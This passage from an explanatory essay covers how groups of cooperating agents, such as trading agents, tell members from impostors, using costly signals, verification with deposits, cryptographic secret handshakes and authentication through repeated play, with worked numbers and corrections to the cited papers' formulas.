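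Traulsen and Nowak compare their model to file-sharing networks, where some people contribute good files and others only download. A network can restrict membership to acquaintances of existing members, but cheats may eventually get in, and the contributors then have to start a new network.

### Signals that are more expensive to fake

A group can't necessarily keep impostors out just by using a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated populations with 100 possible signals, each lowering the sender's payoff by its own amount. Players inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for responding to each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as here, signals that attracted cooperation spread but then attracted exploitation, so the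 population kept moving on to other signals. Cooperation survived, but players defected more often than they cooperated.

In these simulations, any given signal reduced every player's payoff by the same amount, so an impostor could use it as easily as a cooperator could. The researchers also simulated the Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 5 and defecting against a cooperator gives only 3. Almost everyone ended up cooperating and using signals that reduced their payoffs very little. This fits Robson's argument that a signal can last if players gain nothing by cheating on it.

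A signal that is hard to produce separates members from impostors only if it is harder for impostors to produce. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, a degree may be worth the effort only for them. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen formulated a similar idea mathematically for animal signals.

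Suppose acceptance into a group is worth 6 points, and each unit of the signal subtracts 1 point from a member's payoff and 3 from an impostor's. For the retailer's agent, a unit might be a sample shipment. A supplier with real stock can send one cheaply, but a fraud has to buy the goods from someone else. If the group demands s units, a member gains 6 − s and an impostor gains 6 − 3s.

| Units demanded | Member's gain | Impostor's gain | Who sends the signal |
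|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Both |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | Members only |
| 7 | −1 | −15 | Nobody |

Any demand between 2 and 6 units separates members from outsiders. The group should ask for only slightly more than 2, because anything more wastes its members' resources.

Now suppose each unit of the signal takes 3 points from both of them. Both will send a signal of less than 2 units and neither will send one of more than 2, so no required signal size separates them.

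Acceptance may also be worth more to an impostor than to a member. Take a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying out yields 2 points. An honest trader that gets in and meets another honest trader gains 1 point (3 instead of 2), while a cheat that meets an honest trader gains 3 (5 instead of 2). If each unit of the signal takes 1 point from the honest trader and 3 from the cheat, both can send at most one unit without a net loss, so the signal fails even though the cheat loses three times as much per unit. For a signal to work, the ratio of the impostor's loss per unit to the member's must exceed the ratio of their gains from acceptance.

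Long relationships make it easier to keep cheats out with an entry fee. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, an honest trader expects to gain 10 points from acceptance, while a cheat that defects in the first round and gets expelled gains only 3. A flat fee of 5 points would then deter the cheat but not the honest trader. The group has to charge the fee for every new identity, or an expelled cheat could return for free under another name.

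### Do honest signals have to be costly?

A signal can be reliable even if honest senders lose nothing by sending it, as long as impostors would lose too much by faking it. If members lost no points by sending the signal in the table and impostors still lost 3 points a unit, a demand for 3 units would keep impostors out. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signalling without such losses is possible even when interests conflict, and they constructed an example using Grafen's own game.

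*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models players who can become more sophisticated at a cost, which gives them some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated opponent about their preferences and intentions. The effective cost of deception is essentially the cost of the extra sophistication divided by the chance that the deception works. Under some mild assumptions, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than this effective cost.

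In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 2 points by deviating from mutual cooperation. If sophistication lowers a player's payoff by half a point and deception succeeds half the time, the effective cost of deception is 1, which is less than the gain, and cooperation breaks down. If deception succeeds only one time in ten, the effective cost is 5 and cooperation can last. But the main model assumes that players see each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception fails, which is a strong assumption about strangers.

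### Tests that impostors usually fail

A group can also set a test that members are more likely to pass. Such tests are studied in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for self-interested agents who have private information. In *Mechanism Design*, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) model an agent that can claim to be any type but risks getting caught. The probability of getting caught may depend on the agent's true type and the type it claims. An agent that gets caught loses its payment and may have to pay a fine.

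Suppose members pass a test 95% of the time, impostors pass it 5% of the time, and acceptance is again worth 6 points to either. If the test is free, an impostor should always take it, because it might gain 6 points and loses nothing by failing. An impostor that can try as often as it likes will get in after 20 attempts on average.

A deposit that agents lose if they fail changes this. With a deposit of 1 point, an impostor expects 0.05 × 6 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.65 points, so it should not take the test. A member expects 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 1 = 5.65 points. The deposit also helps when members are rare. In the earlier example, most agents that passed were impostors because so many impostors took the test. If the deposit keeps most of them from applying, a pass becomes much better evidence of membership.

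The deposit has to grow as impostors get better at the test. It must be more than 6 points if they pass half the time, and more than 54 if they pass 90% of the time. Members will accept a deposit of up to 114 points, so the test can still work. But if impostors pass 95% of the time, as members do, any deposit large enough to deter them also deters members. A test can replace a costly signal entirely only if impostors always fail it, because then they gain nothing from an attempt, even without a deposit.

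The group could save effort by checking only some applicants, but *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) points out that it would then need a larger fine. If a check always exposes an impostor, the fine again has to be more than 54 points when the group checks 10% of applicants, and more than 594 when it checks 1%.

In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) prove that if fines are high enough, a designer needs to check only a constant number of agents on average, however many there are. But they doubt that anyone could enforce such fines. They also show that if some agents cannot be checked, some problems require a number of checks that grows in proportion to the number of agents.

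In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel have the verifier hear the agent's claim first and then choose a test. They work out when each type has a test that is best at screening out all the others. If the claim "I am a member" has such a test, the verifier can use it every time. Otherwise, the verifier has to consider which impostors are most likely to turn up. For example, a question about the group's history might stop strangers but not former members, while a request for a current document might stop former members but not someone who has stolen one.

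### Which defence suits which group?

Secrecy is the easiest defence, but members reveal a handshake made of moves whenever they play it. A member that opens with C D C C D does so against everyone, so a stranger can learn the code from a single game. This matters a great deal if agents meet again or share records.

Changing the code limits the damage from a leak. In the evolutionary models, players inherit their tags, so nobody has to announce a new one. Trading agents from different firms would need a way to send the new code to every member without impostors seeing it. If they already have one, they can probably recognise each other without the code.

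A costly signal works even if everyone knows exactly what the group demands, but the group must demand more of it as membership becomes more valuable. If acceptance becomes worth 20 points instead of 6, impostors in the earlier example will be willing to produce more than six units of the signal, so requiring three no longer stops them.

A task that only members can do doesn't have this weakness, since a larger prize won't help an agent that can't do it. Answering a challenge with a secret key is such a task, as long as nobody steals the key. But an agent that can do the task may still behave badly afterwards. The amoebas avoid this problem because their signal is the cooperation itself. The nearest equivalent for the supplier's agent would be to deliver the goods before the retailer pays. A cheat can't fake that delivery, although it could still cheat on the next one.

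## How can members recognise each other without revealing membership to outsiders?

A handshake made of moves reveals the group's code to strangers. If agents can exchange messages, they can use cryptography to recognise each other without revealing it. *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements* (Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, 2003) introduced a protocol for this, also called a secret handshake but unrelated to Robson's.

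Their example is a CIA agent who wants to log in to a CIA server. She won't show her credentials unless the server is genuine, and the server won't reveal that it belongs to the CIA to anyone but an agent. If each waits for the other to go first, neither can prove its membership. Trading agents could face the same problem if a supplier gives a secret discount to members of a buying club. A retailer in the club doesn't want to tell every supplier that it is a member, and the supplier doesn't want its other customers to know about the discount.

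Standard tools don't solve this:

- **Certificates.** Ordinary protocols usually send identities and certificates unencrypted before authentication, as *Beyond Secret Handshakes* (2008) points out. Encryption would stop eavesdroppers, but the stranger at the other end would still see the certificate.
- **Group signatures.** These hide which member signed a message, but anyone can check that some member did.
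- **A shared key.** If an outsider gets hold of it, nobody can tell which member leaked it, and the group has to replace everyone's key whenever it expels someone.

### A calculation that only two members can do

The protocol uses points on a special kind of curve. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. Computing sP is quick even if s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP.

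A bilinear pairing, written ê, takes two points and returns a value. Its useful property is that a multiplier can move from one point to the other without changing the result:

ê(sP, Q) = ê(P, sQ).

The group's administrator picks a secret number s and gives each member a pseudonym. A public function H₁ turns any pseudonym into a point. The administrator multiplies each member's point by s and gives the member the result as a secret key. Two members with pseudonyms A and B have the keys sH₁(A) and sH₁(B).

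Each member combines its own key with the other's pseudonym. The first computes ê(sH₁(A), H₁(B)) and the second computes ê(H₁(A), sH₁(B)). These are equal because moving s from one argument to the other doesn't change the value of ê.

We can imitate this with whole numbers, using multiplication as the pairing. Let s = 7, and let the two pseudonyms map to 3 and 5. The keys are 7 × 3 = 21 and 7 × 5 = 35. The first member computes 21 × 5 and the second computes 3 × 35, so both get 105. An outsider that knows 3 and 5 but not 7 can only get 15. The imitation isn't secure, because a member could find s by dividing 21 by 3. On the curve, the equivalent of that division is infeasible.

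### The three messages

Suppose A contacts B.

1. A sends its pseudonym and a new random number.
2. B replies with its own pseudonym, its own random number and a confirming hash. A hash is a short string computed from some data in a way that is infeasible to reverse. B computes this one from the shared value, both pseudonyms, both random numbers and the digit 0.
3. A computes the same hash and compares. If they match, B is a member, and A sends back a hash of the same data with the digit 1 in place of 0. B checks it in the same way.

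Both can then hash the data with the digit 2 to get a key for encrypting the rest of their conversation. The random numbers stop an impostor from replaying an old handshake, and the different digits stop it from sending B's own hash back to B.

B has to send its hash before it knows whether A is a member. This is safe because the hash looks like a random string to anyone who can't compute the shared value.

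The protocol can also check roles. In another of the paper's examples, a traffic policeman called Bob stops a driver called Alice, who wants to be sure he is a real policeman. The administrator had added "cop" to Bob's pseudonym before computing his key, and Alice adds "cop" when she does her half of the calculation. The two values match only if Bob has a policeman's key.

Both parties still need keys from the same administrator's group. *Secret Handshakes with Dynamic and Fuzzy Matching* (Ateniese, Kirsch and Blanton, 2007) describes a scheme that lets each party choose the group the other must belong to and the role it must hold. A supplier from a manufacturers' association could then look for retailers from a buying club. The scheme also allows approximate matches between the parties' attributes.

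One weakness is that A can stop after the second message, knowing that B is a member while B knows nothing about A. Balfanz and colleagues don't consider this serious, because only a member can do it. But a member who wants to expose the others could use it to identify them one by one. *Round-Optimal Privacy Preserving Authenticated Key Exchange Even for Incomplete Sessions* (Bultel and Cisse, 2026) addresses the related problem of protecting privacy when a session breaks off early.

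### What do the proofs promise?

Balfanz and colleagues claim several properties, which rest on different assumptions:

- **Impostors fail.** An outsider without any member's key has a negligible chance of passing. This rests on the bilinear Diffie-Hellman assumption, explained below.
- **Failed attempts reveal nothing.** An outsider can't tell a member's messages from random strings. This rests on the same assumption.
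- **Eavesdroppers learn nothing from the messages.** They can't even tell whether the handshake succeeded. This follows from the previous property.
- **Eavesdroppers can't link two sessions to the same member.** This requires members to use each pseudonym only once, so the administrator has to give them a long list of pseudonyms and keys. The administrator can still link the sessions, because it knows who received each pseudonym.
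- **Neither party can prove the other's membership to anyone else.** This needs no assumption about hard problems, because either party could have made up the whole exchange alone.

The bilinear Diffie-Hellman assumption is that someone who is given P, aP, bP and cP, but not the numbers a, b and c, can't feasibly compute ê(P, P)ᵃᵇᶜ. Suppose aP is the point for an impostor's pseudonym, cP is the point for a member's pseudonym, and b is the group's secret number. To pass as a member, the impostor needs ê(aP, bcP), which equals ê(P, P)ᵃᵇᶜ. An impostor that could reliably pass could therefore compute this value, which contradicts the assumption.

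The proofs, which the paper only outlines, also treat the hash functions' outputs as truly random, a common simplification that no real function satisfies. The guarantee is useful only if the underlying problem is extremely hard to solve. If an impostor evaluates each of the two hash functions a million times, the bound on its chance of success is about 2.7 trillion times the chance of solving that problem.

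*Provably insecure group authentication* (2020) discusses published schemes that authenticate several members at once but have faulty security proofs. In one scheme, each participant broadcasts a number, and the numbers add up to the group's secret if everyone is genuine. The group can use that secret only once, because anyone listening can add up the numbers too.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the bilinear Diffie-Hellman problem, so cryptographers have built handshakes on problems they expect to remain hard for such a machine. *CSH* (2020) presents the first handshake based on coding theory, the field that produced the Southampton team's error-correcting codes. *Secret handshakes* (2023) uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have had less time to look for attacks on these schemes than on the older ones.

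Even a perfect security proof covers only the protocol's messages. An observer can still see that two agents are running the protocol, and if they keep talking afterwards, it probably succeeded. If only one group uses the protocol, both agents must belong to it. Balfanz and colleagues point out that members are therefore best protected when many groups use the protocol. Their test program also reused one pseudonym per member for efficiency, which allowed an observer to link a member's sessions.

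### Testing several groups at once

The administrator's list of pseudonyms shows who took part in any recorded handshake. In *Private Handshakes*, Hoepman (2008) regards this as a serious breach of privacy and proposes two simpler protocols that prevent it.

The first protocol adapts the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the ordinary version, two parties start from a public number g and do their arithmetic modulo a large prime. One picks a secret x and sends gˣ, and the other picks a secret y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper can't feasibly do so. Hoepman replaces g with a number only the group's members know. Two members get the same result and confirm it by exchanging hashes. If one party starts from a different number, the results differ.

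The second protocol finds all the groups that two agents have in common:

1. The agents use an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a temporary key.
2. Each takes its list of group secrets, which it has filled up to a fixed length with random numbers and shuffled. This hides how many groups it belongs to.
3. Each sends a hash of every entry, computed with the temporary key. The two agents use different hash functions, because otherwise an eavesdropper would see the same hash in both lists whenever they shared a group.
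4. Each agent hashes its own secrets with the other's function and looks for matches.

If one agent belongs to ten groups and the other to eight, testing every pair of groups separately would take 80 handshakes. If each list has 20 entries, for example, this protocol takes one exchange in which each agent sends 20 hashes. The group secrets must be long random numbers. If a group used its name as the secret, anyone who guessed the name could find its members and pass as one of them.

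Hoepman bases the security of both protocols on the ordinary Diffie-Hellman assumption and, again, on idealised hash functions. The protocols need so little computation that he suggests them for small devices such as smart cards. A quantum computer would threaten the protocols' security too.

### Can a group protect privacy and still expel members?

Privacy makes it harder to deal with a member who misbehaves. In the protocol of Balfanz and colleagues, the administrator can identify the member from a recorded handshake and tell everyone else to reject its pseudonyms. Expelling a member with 10,000 single-use pseudonyms could add 10,000 entries to the list of rejected pseudonyms, and every other member needs an up-to-date copy. Anyone with the list and recordings of earlier handshakes can also tell which ones involved the expelled member.

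The administrator could instead put an expiry date in each key and stop issuing new keys to the expelled member. Then nobody needs a list, but the expelled member can still pass as a member until its last key expires. Neither method stops the administrator from tracing members who have done nothing wrong.

In Hoepman's protocols, all members of a group hold the same secret, so any message from one of them could have come from another. This protects them from the administrator, but a recorded handshake can't show who misbehaved. To expel a member identified in some other way, the group has to give everyone else a new secret, which takes 999 deliveries in a group of 1,000.

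Balfanz and colleagues considered a version of Diffie-Hellman in which each member gets its own power of a secret number g, but rejected it because members could combine their keys. For example, members holding g³ and g⁵ could compute (g³)²/g⁵ = g and then impersonate anyone in the group without being traceable. Hoepman replies that this objection matters only if the group insists on tracing its members. That seems right, but a group that expects traitors has good reason to trace its members.

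One compromise is verifier-local revocation, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) work with in *Anonymous Authentication and Key Agreement, Revisited*. In its usual form, each member has a token and includes a disguised version of it in its messages, which others can recognise only if they have the token. When the administrator expels a member, it gives that member's token to the others, who can then reject the member without needing new keys. The remaining members stay anonymous to each other, but an administrator that holds everyone's token can trace them all.

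### What if someone lends, steals or copies a key?

All of these protocols establish that whoever is answering can use a member's key, but not that they are authorised to use it.

A member can help an outsider pass as a member without giving it the key. The outsider forwards each message to the member, who sends back the correct reply. The agent at the other end sees exactly the messages it would get from the member directly.

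Balfanz and colleagues note that someone who steals a member's key can impersonate that member and also recognise other members and their roles. One stolen key therefore threatens the whole group's privacy until the other members learn that they should reject it.

A copied key is harder to notice than a missing one, because the owner still has the original. Hoepman argues that nobody can tell two members apart, and the same argument applies to a member and an impostor with a copy of that member's key. Single-use pseudonyms could help, because the member and the impostor might both use the same pseudonym from the copied list. But members would have to compare records to notice the repeat, which would reduce their privacy.

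People lend and lose keys too, but the problem is worse for software agents. If Alice lends someone her membership card, she has to do without it, whereas someone who copies an agent can copy its key too and run a thousand agents that all pass as the original.

An agent's owner can also keep the key and change the agent. Suppose a group tests the supplier's agent, finds that it keeps its agreements and gives it a key. The owner then instructs it to cheat. The handshake still works because the key hasn't changed. The same problem can affect the credentials that today's AI agents carry. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it would prevent copying, but the altered agent could still complete the handshake if the owner let it use the chip.

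## How can a group authenticate its members through play alone?

A handshake usually checks a player only once, at the start. Members can limit the damage done by an impostor who passes it if they keep checking each other for the rest of the game and agree in advance how to respond to a partner that misbehaves.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, describe a group that authenticates its members using only their moves in a game. Two players play the same game for a fixed number of rounds, T. Each has N possible actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player knows its own payoffs, which define its type in this model, but not its partner's.

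For example, suppose the retailer's agent and the supplier's agent have to agree on a delivery slot every day. Each picks morning or evening without seeing the other's choice. If they pick the same slot, each agent gets 1 point for its preferred slot or 0.6 for the other. If they pick different slots, the delivery fails and both get nothing.

### What does the group require of its members?

Members must first be consistent, which means that they have low regret against any partner. Regret is the payoff an agent lost by not playing the single action that would have been best in hindsight. If the agent played a₁, a₂, … and its partner played b₁, b₂, …, the agent's regret is

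R = maxₐ Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where u is the agent's payoff. Suppose the supplier picks morning on seven days out of ten, and a retailer that prefers mornings picks evening every day. The retailer gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points. It would have got 7 by always picking morning, so its regret is 5.2 points, or 0.52 a day.

An agent is consistent if its average regret per round is at most a small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its type and whatever its partner does. This is also called Hannan consistency.

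Consistency doesn't guarantee a good result. If both agents prefer mornings but both always pick evening, neither has any regret, because switching alone would have earned nothing. They get 0.6 points a day when they could have had 1.

The second requirement, compatibility, addresses this. Two agents are compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, both do almost as well as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of a single round. A Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here if no other equilibrium is better for both players. When both prefer mornings, only the equilibrium in which both pick morning qualifies. When their preferences differ, the equilibrium in which both pick evening also qualifies, since each equilibrium suits one player better.

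Loftin and colleagues call a group of agents a "socially intelligent class" if every member is consistent and every two members are compatible. Members can otherwise differ in any way.

Consistency rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators each have a regret of 2 points a round, so a consistent agent has to defect almost all the time. The regret calculation assumes that the partner's moves would have stayed the same, but a partner playing Tit for Tat would have retaliated. The tournament teams described earlier would not qualify as socially intelligent. The model can help the two trading agents agree on a delivery slot, but not trust each other to deliver.

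### The protocol

The group agrees on an opening of k moves for each type, and on an equilibrium to play for each pair of types. This second agreement is a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of coordinating. A member then does the following:

1. It plays the opening for its own type during the first k rounds.
2. If its partner's opening doesn't fit any type, it switches to a fallback strategy for the rest of the game.
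3. Otherwise it plays its part of the agreed equilibrium and keeps track of its own regret.
4. If its regret exceeds a threshold, it switches to the fallback strategy for the rest of the game.

In the delivery example, a single opening move reveals a player's type. On the first day, each agent picks the slot it prefers. If the two pick the same slot, they keep it; otherwise, they use the retailer's slot. But this opening excludes nobody, because both moves are valid. To exclude outsiders, the group needs a longer opening in which most sequences don't fit any type.

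An opening can also look like ordinary work. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025), a later version of the paper, gives the example of two surgeons who have never operated together. Both begin cautiously. Over several operations one speeds up while the other stays cautious, and from this they learn that the first is experienced and the second isn't.

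A member checks its regret because it can't always tell from a single move whether its partner has deviated. If the convention is to pick morning every day, picking evening is an obvious deviation. But some equilibria require players to choose at random, and then any single move could be legitimate. Two players who both follow an equilibrium should have little regret, so large regret suggests that the partner isn't following it.

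The fallback strategy is called multiplicative weights. The agent begins by choosing each action with equal probability. After each round it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × the payoff that action would have earned), and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number η controls how fast it learns. With two actions and 200 rounds, the best value is about 0.17. If mornings would have earned 1 point and evenings nothing on each of the first ten days, the agent picks morning with a probability of about 84% on the eleventh. (In both versions of the paper the exponent has a minus sign, which is correct for losses but would make the agent favour its worst action when u is a payoff.)

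Over T rounds with N actions, the agent's expected regret under this strategy is at most √((T/2) ln N), whatever the partner does. For 200 rounds with two actions, this bound is about 8 points.

### How much can an impostor take?

If an impostor knows the code, passes the opening and then exploits the member, the member's regret rises until it reaches the threshold. The member then switches to the fallback strategy, which limits any further regret. The member's total regret therefore can't exceed the threshold plus that limit.

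The threshold has to be high enough that members rarely reject each other by bad luck. Loftin and colleagues show that a threshold of √(2n ln(2/δ)), where n is the number of rounds after the opening, is enough to keep the chance of a false rejection below δ. The table gives the limits for two actions and δ = 5%, leaving out the opening, which can add at most k points.

| Rounds after the opening | Regret before the switch | Regret after the switch | Total per round |
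|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38 | 9 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 121 | 27 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 384 | 84 | 0.02 |

The protection is weak in short games. In 200 rounds, an impostor could make a member lose up to a quarter of the points at stake. The limit on the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round becomes very small in long games.

These figures are expected values over the member's own random choices. To turn them into a limit that holds with 95% probability, the group has to allow for luck, which adds about 17 points to the total over 200 rounds, or 0.09 a round. In their theorem on this protocol, Loftin and colleagues add the 17 to the average regret instead. The theorem as printed is true but uninformative, because average regret can never be more than 1. The term printed as √((n/2) ln(1/δ)) should be √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Bandyopadhyay and colleagues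 repeat the mistake a year later. The mistake doesn't affect the protocol, because the proof gives the smaller figure once the total is divided by n.

Low regret also protects a member only partly. If an impostor passes the opening and then picks slots at random, the member scores about half of what it would with another member. The member's regret stays small because no fixed choice of slot would have done much better. The protocol stops an impostor from exploiting a member's predictable play, but it can't force the impostor to cooperate.

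However, an impostor often has little reason to misbehave, because the agreed play is an equilibrium and cheating gains it nothing in that round, as in Robson's game with actions A and B. It could still try to steer the member's fallback strategy towards one that suits the impostor better, and researchers have studied how to manipulate learners in this way.

### How many games does an outsider need to watch?

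An outsider without any information about the group can't expect to be accepted. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) argues that, for any socially intelligent class and any sequence of moves, you can build a second class that opens with that sequence as a secret code and falls back on some consistent strategy if the partner gets it wrong. Since the code is arbitrary, no single way of opening can work with every class.

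The 2024 paper considers an outsider that has recordings of members playing each other. The outsider might be an impostor or a well-meaning newcomer, and both need the same information to pass.

With N actions and k rounds, there are Nᵏ possible openings for each player and N²ᵏ possible histories for the pair. Suppose the outsider has seen M different histories. The calculation then has three steps:

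1. The group uses all N²ᵏ histories equally often, so the outsider meets one it hasn't seen with probability 1 − M/N²ᵏ.
2. In that case it can only guess its k moves, and it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/Nᵏ.
3. It always succeeds with a history it has seen, so its chance of failing is

P(fail) = (1 − 1/Nᵏ)(1 − M/N²ᵏ).

To keep this below a limit f, the outsider needs

M ≥ N²ᵏ(1 − f Nᵏ/(Nᵏ − 1)).

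The next table shows the result for two actions and a failure limit of 10%. The last column is the average number of games the outsider would have to watch to see that many different histories, allowing for repeats.

| Rounds in the opening | Possible histories | Different histories needed | Games to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 57 | about 140 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 919 | about 2,300 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 14,733 | about 37,600 |

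The formula in the 2024 paper has N − 1 in a denominator where the algebra gives Nᵏ − 1. With the printed formula, an outsider would need 397 histories in the first row, but only 64 exist. The paper also gives two rates for how M grows with k, N²ᵏ in the theorem and N³ᵏ in its proof. The theorem must be right because only N²ᵏ histories exist.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every history identifies a type and calls for its own response. If the group used every possible history, every opening would be valid and the second step of the protocol would never reject anybody. An outsider that guessed wrong would look like a member of another type.

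Most groups would also have far fewer types than this. If each type has a fixed opening, as in the tournament handshakes, an outsider can copy one from a single recording and doesn't need the other 918. The larger number applies only if the correct moves depend on what the partner plays and follow no pattern an outsider could work out. A good learner will probably find a rule such as playing the opposite of the partner's last move after a few games.

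### A challenge that changes every time

In the later version, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues replaced this calculation with one that doesn't need so many types, and their new example has only one. During the first k − 1 rounds, each member plays random moves, which serve as a challenge to the other. In round k, each must answer the other's challenge with the correct move, given by the group's secret rule that assigns an answer to every possible challenge.

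As in the cryptographic handshakes, replaying an old exchange doesn't help an outsider. It can answer correctly only if it has seen the same challenge before or guesses right.

Each player has N − 1 ordinary actions that earn it 1 point whatever the partner does, and one action that earns it nothing. A member that gets a wrong answer plays the worthless action for the rest of the game. The researchers measure the outsider's failure by its altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's payoff falls short of what it would get in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium. If the outsider has recordings of K games, its expected altruistic regret is at least

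((T − k)/e) × ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × min{1/2, ((N − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(2K + 1)}.

In a game with three actions, an opening of eleven rounds and 100 rounds after it, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible challenges. An outsider with 1,000 recordings makes its partner lose at least 9 points on average. With 10,000 recordings, that minimum falls to about 1 point. If the opening lasts 21 rounds instead, there are over a million possible challenges, and even 10,000 recordings make no difference to the minimum.

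The number of challenges grows like (N − 1)ᵏ, much slower than the N²ᵏ of the earlier calculation, because an outsider only has to know the answer to its partner's moves. The example is also weak as a security measure because the answer is a single move. With three actions, an outsider that guesses between the two ordinary ones passes half the time. A group worried about impostors could require several answers.

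A member that punishes an outsider by giving up its own points for the rest of the game isn't consistent. A second result therefore covers socially intelligent classes whose members switch to a consistent strategy after a failed handshake. The outsider can still do badly, because it may never learn its partner's preferences. In one example, each player's payoff depends only on the other's action. The partner has no regret whatever it does, so its moves need not reveal its preferences, and the outsider has to guess which action would help the partner.

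Consistency also limits the length of the handshake. An opening can lose up to 1 point a round, and a consistent member can have a total regret of at most εT. With 200 rounds and ε = 0.05, the handshake can last about ten rounds. The proof sketch for the second result uses this limit, but the inequality in the theorem is reversed. The conference paper only sketches both proofs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

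### Recognising a target class

Earlier researchers had designed agents that treat opponents they recognise differently from those they don't. In 2004, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed judging a learning agent by how well it plays against a chosen target class of opponents, an approach called targeted learning. The agent must eventually play as well as possible against any opponent in the class and cooperate with copies of itself. Against anyone else, it only has to play safe.

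In 2005 they targeted the class of opponents that react only to an agent's last few moves. An agent can test whether an opponent belongs to this class by checking whether it responds the same way whenever those moves are the same, as it should. With two actions and a memory of three moves, the agent has only eight situations to check. Tit for Tat belongs to this class, but grim trigger doesn't, because it defects forever after a single defection. In 2010 Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone followed with an algorithm that, with high probability, learns a nearly optimal response to opponents with limited memory in a manageable number of rounds.

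The class usually excludes other learners, whose behaviour may depend on the entire history of play. When two different learning agents meet, each may conclude that the other is outside its class and fall back on a safe but uncooperative strategy. To prevent this, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek required members to become consistent against every partner within a fixed number of rounds.

In their 2023 model, both players know each other's payoffs, so they don't need an opening handshake. Members play the agreed equilibrium from the first round. If their regret gets too high, they switch to multiplicative weights in one version and to fictitious play in another. In fictitious play, an agent plays the best response to the average of its partner's past moves. The researchers added the handshake a year later, when they made payoffs private.

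### Imitate first, then commit

Because members stay consistent even with strangers, a newcomer doesn't have to imitate them for the whole game. Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy they call imitate-then-commit. The newcomer has recordings of members' games and proceeds as follows:

1. For the first m rounds, it does what members did after the same history. If it hasn't seen the history before, it picks a move at random.
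2. It records how often each combination of moves occurred in those m rounds.
3. It draws one of its partner's moves at random, in proportion to how often the partner played it.
4. For the rest of the game, it plays the mixture of actions that it used itself in the rounds when its partner made that move.

Suppose that in ten days of imitation both agents picked morning eight times and evening twice. The newcomer then has an 80% chance of committing to mornings and a 20% chance of committing to evenings. A consistent partner has to go along, since it would build up regret if it didn't. If the partner prefers mornings, it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 points a day, the same as it averaged during the imitation.

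The researchers call this coercing the partner, but the partner does at least as well, on average, as it did during the first m rounds. The imitation gets the partner to play as it would with another member. Without it, the newcomer might commit to something the partner can adapt to but doesn't like.

In the 2025 version, the newcomer's average altruistic regret is at most

D + ε₁ + δ₁ + ((T − m)/T)(ε₀ + δ₀), where D = min{1, N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ m log K / K}.

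Here ε₀ and δ₀ measure how far members fall short of perfect consistency over the whole game, and ε₁ and δ₁ how far they fall short of perfect compatibility in the first m rounds. D is the error from imperfect imitation, and it shrinks as the number of recorded games, K, increases. (The 2024 version has the total regret on the left, although its proof is about the average, and lets D go as high as m, although it bounds a difference between probabilities.)

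The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with m, the length of the imitation, and no longer with T, the length of the game. With two actions and m = 5, about 3 million recordings bring D down to 0.1, whereas imitating a member throughout a 200-round game would involve a factor of about 2⁴⁰². The 3 million figure is a worst case. There are only 1,024 possible five-round histories, and a newcomer would probably need far fewer games to learn them.

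But m = 5 may be too short. The bound is useful only if members' average payoff over the first m rounds, including the handshake, is already close to what they would get in a good equilibrium. If two members earn nothing during a five-round handshake and 1 point a round afterwards, it takes 50 rounds for their average to reach 0.9. With m = 50, the factor N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ is about 5 × 10³⁰, and no newcomer could watch enough games to benefit from the guarantee. In practice, a newcomer would have to find patterns in the recordings, which this strategy doesn't attempt.

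The commitment also works slightly less well than the example suggests, because a consistent partner has low regret over the whole game but not necessarily over its last part. Suppose the two agents alternated perfectly between mornings and evenings during the imitation. The partner then did much better than it could have by always picking the same slot, so it can respond badly to the newcomer's commitment for a while and still have low regret overall. Each round of imitation can offset at most one point of these later losses, so the effect is small if m is small compared with T.

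### Partners that don't forgive

Imitate-then-commit fails if members are compatible with each other but not consistent. Such members might follow a handshake and a convention perfectly and punish any mistake with grim trigger. A newcomer would have to imitate them without error until the end. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it has a 13% chance of playing 200 rounds without a mistake.

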